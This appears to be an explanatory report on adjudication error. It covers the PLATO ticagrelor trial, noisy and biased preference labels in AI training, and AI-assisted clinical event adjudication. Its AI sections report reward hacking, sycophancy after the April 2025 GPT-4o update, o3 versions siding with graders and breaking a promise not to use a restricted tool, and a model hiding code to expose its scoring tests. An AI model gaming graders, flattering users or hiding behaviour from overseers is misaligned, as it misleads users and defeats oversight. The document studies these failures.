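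The doubts began at the FDA, which didn't approve the first application for ticagrelor. Patients in the United States had done worse on the drug, with a 27% higher risk of the main outcome. *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for the medical journal The BMJ, reports that FDA medical officer Thomas Marciniak reviewed the second application in 2011, found serious problems with data quality and recommended against approval, but his superiors approved the drug anyway. FDA's *Approval Package* from 2015 describes ticagrelor as superior to clopidogrel for at least the first 12 months after an acute coronary syndrome.

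Much of the argument about adjudication concerns heart attacks. The first two rows below, from Doshi, cover heart attacks that counted towards the main result. The last two, from the investigators' own analysis, *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, cover all heart attacks in the trial.

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, site investigators | 504 | 548 |
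| Main result, committee | 504 | 593 |
| All, site investigators | 580 | 618 |
| All, committee | 610 | 689 |

In the main result, the committee added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. These are net figures, so the committee may still have changed individual ticagrelor cases. In the wider count, it added 71 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and 30 to the ticagrelor group, and the hazard ratio for heart attack fell from 0.88 (0.78 to 1.00) to 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95). The investigators call the two results similar, and the estimates are close, but only the committee's result was statistically significant.

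Doshi also found 20 deaths on which the committee had recorded a "major" disagreement and never resolved it. Seventeen of the patients had been on clopidogrel and three on ticagrelor. In six cases, the final cause of death changed whether the death counted in the main result, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. Six events can't account for a difference of 150 events between the groups, but the pattern is a reason to ask whether somebody knew which drug each patient was taking.

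In *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) reviewed a list of 10,704 adjudicated events obtained from the FDA through legal action. The committee had disagreed with the doctors on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main result. These differences favoured ticagrelor in 139 cases and clopidogrel in 72. The paper also cites FDA reviews as showing that the doctors' verdicts alone would have given a non-significant hazard ratio of 0.92 (p = 0.095).

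The paper's statistics are unreliable. It gives a ratio of 2.31 for heart attacks with a confidence interval of 2.79 to 43.94, and a ratio of 1.37 for strokes with an interval of 2.66 to 63.28, but a confidence interval must contain its own estimate. The ratios also don't match the paper's counts, since it reports 2.51 for 139 divided by 72, which is 1.93. The paper puts the odds of such an imbalance arising by chance at 1 in 485 trillion, but a simple test that assumes each disagreement was equally likely to favour either drug gives about 1 in 200,000.

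Even that test overstates the evidence against the committee. If ticagrelor works, patients on clopidogrel have more real events for doctors to miss, so a blinded committee that finds missed events will add more of them to the clopidogrel group. The clopidogrel group had 54% of the events in the main result, so about 114 of the 211 disagreements should have favoured ticagrelor, but 139 did. Chance would produce an excess that large less than once in 1,000 trials, assuming the disagreements were independent. The imbalance therefore still needs an explanation, even though the critics' arithmetic is wrong.

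The formula helps narrow down the explanations. If the committee was right and the doctors' errors were equally common in both groups, missed events would have left the ratio near 0.84. To raise it to 0.92, the doctors would have had to report a false event in roughly one of every ten event-free patients, for a total of more than 3,000 events. The p-value of 0.095 implies that they reported only about 1,600. Errors equally common in both groups are therefore an unlikely cause, which leaves chance and errors that were more common in one group.

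Any error that differed between the treatment groups could have come from the doctors as easily as from the committee. Doshi notes that later studies found more bleeding and breathlessness on ticagrelor. A doctor who guessed the drug from these symptoms might have judged a new episode of chest pain differently, and the committee might have picked up the same clues from the file. Serebruany and colleagues suggest that the committee may have received incomplete files for ticagrelor patients, in which case even perfectly blinded adjudicators would have produced a biased count. They admit they have no proof that the adjudicators were unblinded or biased.

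A biased committee wouldn't easily explain the US result, because the same committee judged events from every country. Its disagreements with American doctors favoured ticagrelor 259 times and clopidogrel 234 times, much the same balance as in the whole trial. Critics link the poor US result to hospital monitoring, which AstraZeneca, the maker of ticagrelor, did itself in most countries but not in the United States. AstraZeneca blamed the high doses of aspirin that American patients took. Both explanations concern what happened before the files reached the committee.

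The trial's leaders and the company reject the accusations. Doshi reports that Robert Harrington and Lars Wallentin, who chaired the trial, have accused the critics of "bad science" and of picking out convenient results. The US Department of Justice opened an inquiry in October 2013 and closed it in August 2014. AstraZeneca expressed "absolute confidence in the integrity of the PLATO trial" in *US DOJ Closes Investigation into Plato* (2014). Replying to The BMJ's *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug* (2013), the trial's academic leaders wrote that the decision to close the inquiry should remove any remaining doubts. They declared that AstraZeneca had given their institutions grants for the trial.

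The department later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the lawsuit that raised them. This counts in the trial's favour, but a decision not to join a fraud case doesn't establish that each of the adjudicators' verdicts was right. AstraZeneca has not changed its position, and told Fierce Pharma that it was confident in its trials (*AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta*).

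Most of the people involved have a stake in the dispute. Victor Serebruany, the reanalysis's lead author, brought that lawsuit against AstraZeneca in 2012. Marciniak, now retired from the FDA, is one of his co-authors. Doshi used data that Serebruany had obtained, but first verified them through a separate request. The criticisms from the FDA, The BMJ and the reanalysis are therefore not fully independent. On the other side, Kenneth Mahaffey co-chaired PLATO's adjudication committee, and he and Harrington led the PURSUIT analyses that supply much of the evidence on how well such committees work.

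Fewer patients died of any cause on ticagrelor (4.5% against 5.9%), and adjudicators' decisions about the cause of a death can't change that count, although Doshi reports that the published total left out 45 deaths discovered after patients had withdrawn consent. Whether ticagrelor is better in ordinary practice is a separate question from whether adjudicator error changed the trial's result. Doshi cites a series of later studies that found no advantage, while Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025) announces a reply to The BMJ from two researchers who disagree.

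A new committee could settle much of the dispute by judging the 211 cases again without knowing the treatments or the earlier verdicts, as TIMI did for TECOS. Staff would have to rebuild the files from hospital records, because a new committee reading incomplete files would repeat any bias in them.

### Which AI comparisons behave like a blinded trial

The closest match in AI evaluation is comparing two models' average scores from adjudicators who don't know which model wrote which answer. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 70%, and the adjudicators accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The formula gives observed scores of 76% and 69%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better model still scores higher, and the developer can make up for the lost precision by adding questions.

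The match depends on the errors being even, and hiding the models' names doesn't guarantee that. In a well-blinded drug trial, the case files from the two groups look alike, but in a comparison of models, the main item in the file is the answer, and its style comes from the model. Suppose B writes so persuasively that the adjudicators accept half of its wrong answers. Its observed score rises to 78%, and it beats the better model under blinded grading. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made errors of this kind, often switching to the worse answer once it was the longer one. Comparing two versions of one model with similar styles is safer than comparing two models from different companies.

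A developer can check by giving the adjudicators some answers from each model that are already known to be right or wrong, and working out sensitivity and specificity for each model separately. Rearranging the formula then recovers the true score:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

For model B, with a specificity of 0.5, this gives (0.78 − 0.5)/0.4 = 70%. Errors in the inputs carry over into the corrected score. If the specificity is estimated from 200 known wrong answers, its margin of error is about seven percentage points, which alone means B's true score could be anywhere from about 64% to 74%.

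Adjudicator errors differ between two models when different panels grade them, or when one panel grades them months apart and its standard drifts in between. The comparison then loses the protection of a blinded trial, even if every adjudicator is careful and blinded. Having the same people grade both models' answers in one shuffled queue avoids this.

Rare harms are a problem even when reviewers' error rates are the same for both models. Suppose 0.10% of an old model's outputs and 0.05% of a new one's are harmful, and reviewers have the same sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.99 as the committee in the first example. They will report harm rates of 1.08% and 1.04%. The true rate has halved, but the reported rate falls by only about 4%. Both reported rates are also more than ten times the true rates, which matters if the developer has promised to stay below a fixed limit.

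Reviewing single flagged outputs and training on human verdicts don't resemble a blinded trial, since neither depends only on an average.

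## Training an AI system on fallible verdicts

Random mistakes in human verdicts mainly increase the number of labels needed to train a model, but systematic mistakes can leave the model worse than it was before training. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix systematic mistakes.

### What random flips cost

The standard model of preference labels, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is the reward model's formula from the tax example. Written as odds, it becomes

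$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = e^{\,r_1 - r_2}$$

Each extra point of reward for an answer multiplies the odds that people prefer it by about 2.7. Adding ten points to both answers leaves those odds the same, so the labels can show which answer people like more, but not whether either is good.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add mistakes to this model by giving every label the same chance, $\varepsilon$, of naming the wrong winner. If people really prefer the first answer with probability $p$, the stored labels favour it with probability

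$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the preferred answer still receives most of the labels, so the ranking does not change. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ equals $s + c - 1$ in the trial formula when sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ are both $1-\varepsilon$.

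The flips do shrink the margin. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first answer. If a quarter of the labels flip, only 55% favour it, and its lead over an even split falls from ten points to five. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs four times as many to see the lead equally clearly. In general, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about

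$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. The rule works best for close comparisons. Measuring a 90% preference equally precisely takes about nine times as many labels when a quarter of them flip, though lopsided comparisons need few labels to begin with.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment-scoring program supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of 10,000 preference labels at random. By the formula, those labels carried about as much information as 400 clean ones. The model reached an average reward of 0.99 when trained directly on clean labels and 0.88 when trained on the flipped ones. Changing the training formula to subtract the expected effect of the flips brought the average back to 0.99. When the labels were instead used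 to train a separate reward model, the three figures were 0.99, 0.78 and 0.94. The correction requires an estimate of the flip rate, which the researchers knew because they had set it themselves.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in three public collections at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and nearly 48% for SHP. If the SHP figure described random flips, its 355,456 labels would carry only as much information as about 700 clean ones. Estimates that high probably count sincere differences of taste as noise. The paper also finds more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise treats the chance of a flip as depending on the content of the two answers. Mistakes that depend on content can favour one kind of answer, as differential errors in a trial favour one treatment.

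### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose raters slightly overvalue a confident tone, rewarding $q + 0.3f$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $f$ is how confident it sounds. This bias would be hard to notice in the labels, because when two answers are equally good and one sounds a point more confident, raters would choose the more confident one only 57% of the time.

Moving the model away from its starting point takes effort, which costs $q^2/2 + 0.05f^2$. Tone is much cheaper to change than quality. Training then maximises

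$$q + 0.3f - \frac{q^2}{2} - 0.05f^2$$

and stops where one more unit of either would cost as much as it earns, which means $1 - q = 0$ and $0.3 - 0.1f = 0$. The model ends with $q = 1$ and $f = 3$, and approval has risen from 0 to 1.9. But if unwarranted confidence misleads users and does 0.5 of harm per unit, the true value of the answers is $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$. The untrained model, at zero on both scales, was better.

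The damage comes late. If training changes $q$ and $f$ at a rate proportional to what each still has to gain, the model passes through these stages:

| Training time | Quality | Confidence | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.57 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.59 | 1.78 | −0.30 |
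| End | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.90 | −0.50 |

Early in training, most of the increase in approval comes from real improvement. Later, the model has little room to improve in quality, and nearly all further increases come from tone. A developer who tracked only approval would see what looked like steady progress throughout.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on tone being easier to change than quality. If the two were equally hard to change, $f$ would stop at 0.3 and the true value would end at 0.85. But when tone is easier to change, even raters who choose the more confident of two equal answers just 55% of the time cancel the whole benefit of training. Collecting ten times as many labels would only measure the raters' bias more precisely. Testing the raters beforehand gives little warning, because the untrained model's answers hardly differ in confidence. Raters who judge those answers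 accurately may still misjudge the ones that training later produces.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for training that increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls.

Length, formatting and agreement with the user can each serve as $f$. Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake to one that corrects it 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4. If each kind of answer always earns the same reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 5$, far more often than the raters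 preferred agreement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measures how common such gaps are, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one. For each question, it compares the scores that public reward models gave to 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. In a further test, a model wrote several replies to each question and only the highest-scoring one was kept. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the rest. The same reward model therefore made some answers better and others worse, which an average over all the questions could hide.

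### Two sets of medical labels

An experiment with medical scores shows how much changing the labels can matter. MedCalc-Bench contains 11,000 questions that ask a model to read a patient's notes and calculate one of 55 common scores. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes and short programs to calculate the scores, and treated the results as ground truth. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in both steps. In one case, GPT-4 apparently recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin. In another, a program counted part of a coma score twice and returned 16 instead of 12, although the scale's maximum is 15.

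The researchers had AI agents recalculate the answers without seeing the originals, and generally kept a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed on it. At least 286 of the 1,047 original test answers (27%) differed from the new ones by more than the benchmark's tolerance or turned out to be impossible to calculate from the notes. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, with one physician per case. The recalculated answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases, and the original answers matched in 10.

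The team next trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On 887 new cases, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%.

The gap of nearly nine points doesn't measure the value of physicians' corrections, because AI agents produced the new training labels. The agents' answers also served as the marking key for both copies, which favoured the second copy because it had trained on labels from the same source. The physicians' verdicts suggest that the new key was much better than the old one, so some of the gap is probably real. But the new key was wrong too on 13 of the 50 disputed cases.

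The experiment also can't separate the effects of random and systematic errors. If a program always counts the same item twice, a model trained on its answers can learn that mistake as a rule, whereas scattered wrong numbers have no rule to learn. Training a third copy on answers with the same share of random errors would have shown how much of the loss came from learning wrong rules. Ye and colleagues see some resilience in the result, since changing 27% of the labels moved the score by less than nine points.

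### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this behavior before release.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

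People who press the thumbs-up button are judging replies to their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that such labels are the most strongly biased towards agreement, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture, but nobody has tested it on the GPT-4o data.

OpenAI's standard tests before the launch showed no problem, but none of the tests that governed launches measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough evidence of a problem to change the model's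 standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of verdict as the new training signal. If users prefer agreeable replies, a model trained to be agreeable will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, so their vague unease provided information that a larger user trial would not have. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

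This account is OpenAI's own and is tentative about causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using the feedback.

### Models that respond to their grader

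A model can learn a feature its raters like, such as a confident or agreeable tone. It could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply that, whatever it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They point out that it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

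Their test trains two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader that scores the model's code rewards one way of building a list, while users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both ways work equally well, so if each copy adopts the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicts with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

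The researchers applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

A further test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a coding task it could not finish without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

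| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. After it saw documents describing a grader who rewards honesty, it almost never did, even though the same documents described the leadership as wanting the task finished. A reviewer who saw only the copy given those documents would have thought it very trustworthy.

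The method also passed two checks on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. A copy that another group had trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a second cheating model, which had learned the habit less strongly, shifted much less.

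The results come from unreleased versions of one model on coding tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured the grader. The grader was also a program, so the study doesn't show that models learn to please human adjudicators. Højmark and colleagues warn that when graders make mistakes, whether they are people or programs, a model can learn to produce work that looks correct instead of work that is correct. A model that behaves well when it detects a grader may also pass a human audit and act differently afterwards.

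### Can developers contain the problem?

Most developers would not train a model as in the worked example, on one group's fixed taste for as long as approval keeps rising. They limit how far training can move the model, collect fresh labels as its answers change, write down principles for good answers, and combine several reward signals. These measures are meant to keep a slight bias among raters from growing into serious harm. Recent evidence suggests that each one reduces the harm without eliminating it.

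The usual limit is a penalty on how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula, fitted in experiments from 2023, for how the true reward changes with this distance $K$:

$$R = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2K$$

The true reward peaks where $\sqrt{K} = d_1/(2d_2)$, and the gain is gone once $K$ reaches four times its value at the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains that the researchers could measure the true reward in those experiments because a fixed reward model stood in for human annotators. A developer with real raters can't find the peak as easily. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested a rule for when to stop adding candidate answers to choose from. The rule limited the damage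 on problems where reward hacking occurred but didn't improve accuracy on the others. Even stopping at the best point only partly corrects for the raters' bias. In the worked example, it gives a true value of 0.59, compared with 1 for a model trained on raters with no preference for confidence.

New human labels help most when the reward model has misjudged unfamiliar answers that people would judge correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before. If the raters are biased, new labels from the same raters will contain the same bias.

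Written principles have been tested in more detail. In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the model's reward depends on how many the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge. For criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, they counted how often all three leading models on a reference panel marked them as unmet.

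| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A better judge therefore made a large difference. The weak judge often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Its scores kept rising after the panel's had peaked, so they didn't show when to stop training.

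The criteria caused a second problem that the better judge couldn't solve. The panel compared medical answers from the model trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. Its members chose the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the criteria, but chose the original on 78.4% when asked for an overall judgement without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, while under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

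The judges were AI models, which may dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition. Still, the reversal on the same questions is hard to explain unless the criteria left out something the judges otherwise valued.

Varying the grading criteria during training makes them harder for a model to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They then scored the model on separate questions, using both the cheap judge from training and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. In ordinary training on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping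 criteria reduced that fall to between 16.4 and 18.0 points, a worthwhile improvement, though most of the decline remained.

Combining several reward models has a similar limit. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that the combined models share systematic errors, so they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, just as a panel of adjudicators can't correct a mistake that all its members make. The benefit depends on whether the second signal has a different bias. In the worked example, averaging the raters' reward with an equally weighted signal that ignores tone would halve the bias, and the final true value would rise from −0.5 to 0.25. A second signal with the same bias toward confidence would change nothing. In OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, the extra signal made matters worse because it weakened the influence of a better one.

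Released models still show traces of the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. They also report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned a grader and the prompt gave it no reason to.

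A developer can catch more of this by keeping one group of adjudicators out of training. At several points during training, the group would judge new answers already known to be right or wrong. If the group accepts more and more of the wrong answers, the model is learning to make wrong answers convincing. OpenAI's expert testers came close to this role, and the company has since committed to blocking launches based on impressions like theirs, even when user trials look good. The group stays independent only if the developer uses it sparingly, because training 50 versions of a model and releasing the one the group likes best also optimises against the group.

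## Using AI to assist or replace adjudicators

Careful human review takes a lot of time, so trial researchers and AI developers have begun to give some of the work to AI. The AI can suggest a verdict for a person to confirm, settle the clear cases and leave the rest to people, or settle every case. As people do less of the review, they have fewer chances to notice the AI's mistakes.

### When the AI suggests and a person decides

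*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's verdicts. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Online workers chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each excerpt. Five people labelled each one, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

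Without seeing GPT-4's list of suggested themes, the majority of workers chose 40% of the themes on it. When workers could see the list, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions saved no time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time was probably spent on an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who had suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

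The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though its answers were the same each time. The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, and assisted workers found it in 19.

The assisted labels were no longer independent of GPT-4, so they could not be used to test it. They were not necessarily worse, though, because people choosing among 20 themes will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them.

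Showing adjudicators an AI's verdict can make both the panel and the AI look more reliable without making either more accurate. Suppose an AI system and two adjudicators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases. If both adjudicators see the AI's verdict and each copies it in a random half of cases, they are still right 80% of the time, but they agree with each other on 76% of cases and with the AI on 84%.

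To test whether AI suggestions help adjudicators, researchers need reference answers that people produced without those suggestions. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, had such answers from a dermatologist who had read the charts of 160 cancer patients and decided which of them had suffered a skin reaction to immunotherapy. Two pairs of non-dermatologists then judged the same question. One pair worked without AI, and the other saw a verdict from a system built on GPT-4o and the supporting excerpts from the patients' notes.

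| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Kappa between the two reviewers | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Copying could explain the rise in kappa, but it doesn't easily explain the gain in accuracy, because the AI system alone had a lower sensitivity (0.82) and specificity (0.88) in a separate test on 100 patients' notes than the assisted pair did. The reviewers probably used the excerpts to catch some of the system's errors. But each group had only two people, and the paper doesn't say that the researchers assigned them at random, so the assisted pair may have been better reviewers. The paper says that the AI cut review time by about half, but the reviewers estimated 15 minutes without it and 10 with it, a saving of a third.

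Excerpts chosen by an AI can change adjudicators' verdicts even when the AI suggests no answer. *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool* describes software that highlights passages about patients' memory and thinking. Clinicians who used it sometimes disagreed with earlier unaided reviews, and in every such case they called a patient normal whom the unaided reviewers had called impaired. The researchers found that the tool had highlighted reassuring sentences that are easy to miss in a long chart. It may therefore have helped clinicians correct real mistakes, but a tool that was better at finding reassuring sentences than worrying ones would produce the same pattern.

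A developer can keep some verdicts independent by asking adjudicators to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Doing this for every case would cancel any time the AI saves, but doing it for a random tenth of cases is enough to show how often the AI's answers change adjudicators' minds. The developer should use only those first answers to score the AI.

### When the AI decides the clear cases

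Another way to divide the work is to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high. A typical model estimates the probability that each event meets the trial's definition, so a case at 0.97 or 0.03 is clearer than one at 0.55. Researchers can send people every case below a certainty cut-off, or a fixed share of all cases, starting with the least certain.

In *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues tested a model on DELIVER, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin in 6,063 patients with heart failure. The model, trained on hospital admissions from three other trials, agreed with DELIVER's adjudication committee on 83% of possible heart failure admissions. Its classifications were uncertain for 16% of them, and the researchers calculated that having people review those would have raised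 agreement to 91% and reduced the manual work by 84%.

*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) gives the number of possible events as 1,597, so by those percentages the model disagreed with the committee on about 270. Sending the uncertain cases to people would have removed about 130 of these disagreements. The model did no better than chance on those cases, so flagging them was justified. But the remaining 140 or so disagreements, more than half the total, were on cases not flagged as uncertain.

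The 91% is also a slight overestimate. Nobody reviewed the uncertain cases again, so the calculation presumably assumes that human reviewers would have agreed with the committee every time. If they had agreed with it as often as the two TECOS committees agreed with each other, overall agreement would have been about 88%.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that measured certainty differently. OpenAI's o1-mini gave the verdicts, and a second model, trained on past adjudications, rated how confident to be in each one. The researchers tested the pair on PARADISE-MI, a trial in patients who had just had a heart attack. The last column below is an approximation based on their figures.

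| Type of event | Uncertain, for people to judge | Disagreement on confident verdicts | Share of all disagreements that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARADISE-MI, deaths | 31% | 3% | 15% |
| PARADISE-MI, heart attacks | 54% | 11% | 21% |
| PARADISE-MI, strokes | 19% | 12% | 60% |
| DELIVER, heart failure | 16% | 11% | 53% |

For heart attacks, the system left few confident disagreements mainly because it sent more than half the cases to people. Sending more cases to people catches more errors, but it reduces the time the AI saves.

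A model can be confident in a wrong verdict because its confidence depends on what is in the file. If a discharge summary gives the wrong diagnosis without qualification, the case looks clear. If a scan is missing, the file may contain no sign that it ever existed. A model trained on committee verdicts can also be confident in a wrong answer because the committee always made the same mistake. These errors don't move the model's estimated probability towards 0.5, so raising the cut-off won't reliably find them. People have to read a random sample of the confident verdicts. In DELIVER, a sample of 200 would have contained about 21 disagreements and been large enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about four percentage points.

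These errors barely changed the trials' results. In DELIVER, the hazard ratio for heart failure admissions was 0.76 with the AI's verdicts alone and 0.77 with the committee's. In PARADISE-MI, the hazard ratios for the combined outcome were 0.91 and 0.90. As with human error, mistakes that affect both treatment groups equally have little effect on the comparison between them.

In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for EUCLID, a trial that compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in patients with narrowed leg arteries. They developed their system, ADAPT-CEC, on another trial and adapted it to EUCLID with only 20 suspected events of each type. In the hybrid version, people judged the 30% of cases that the system was least certain about.

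| Who decided | Committee's events found | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | All, by definition | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| ADAPT-CEC with people | 95.6% | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| GPT-4 alone | 76.3% | 1.06 (0.95–1.19) |

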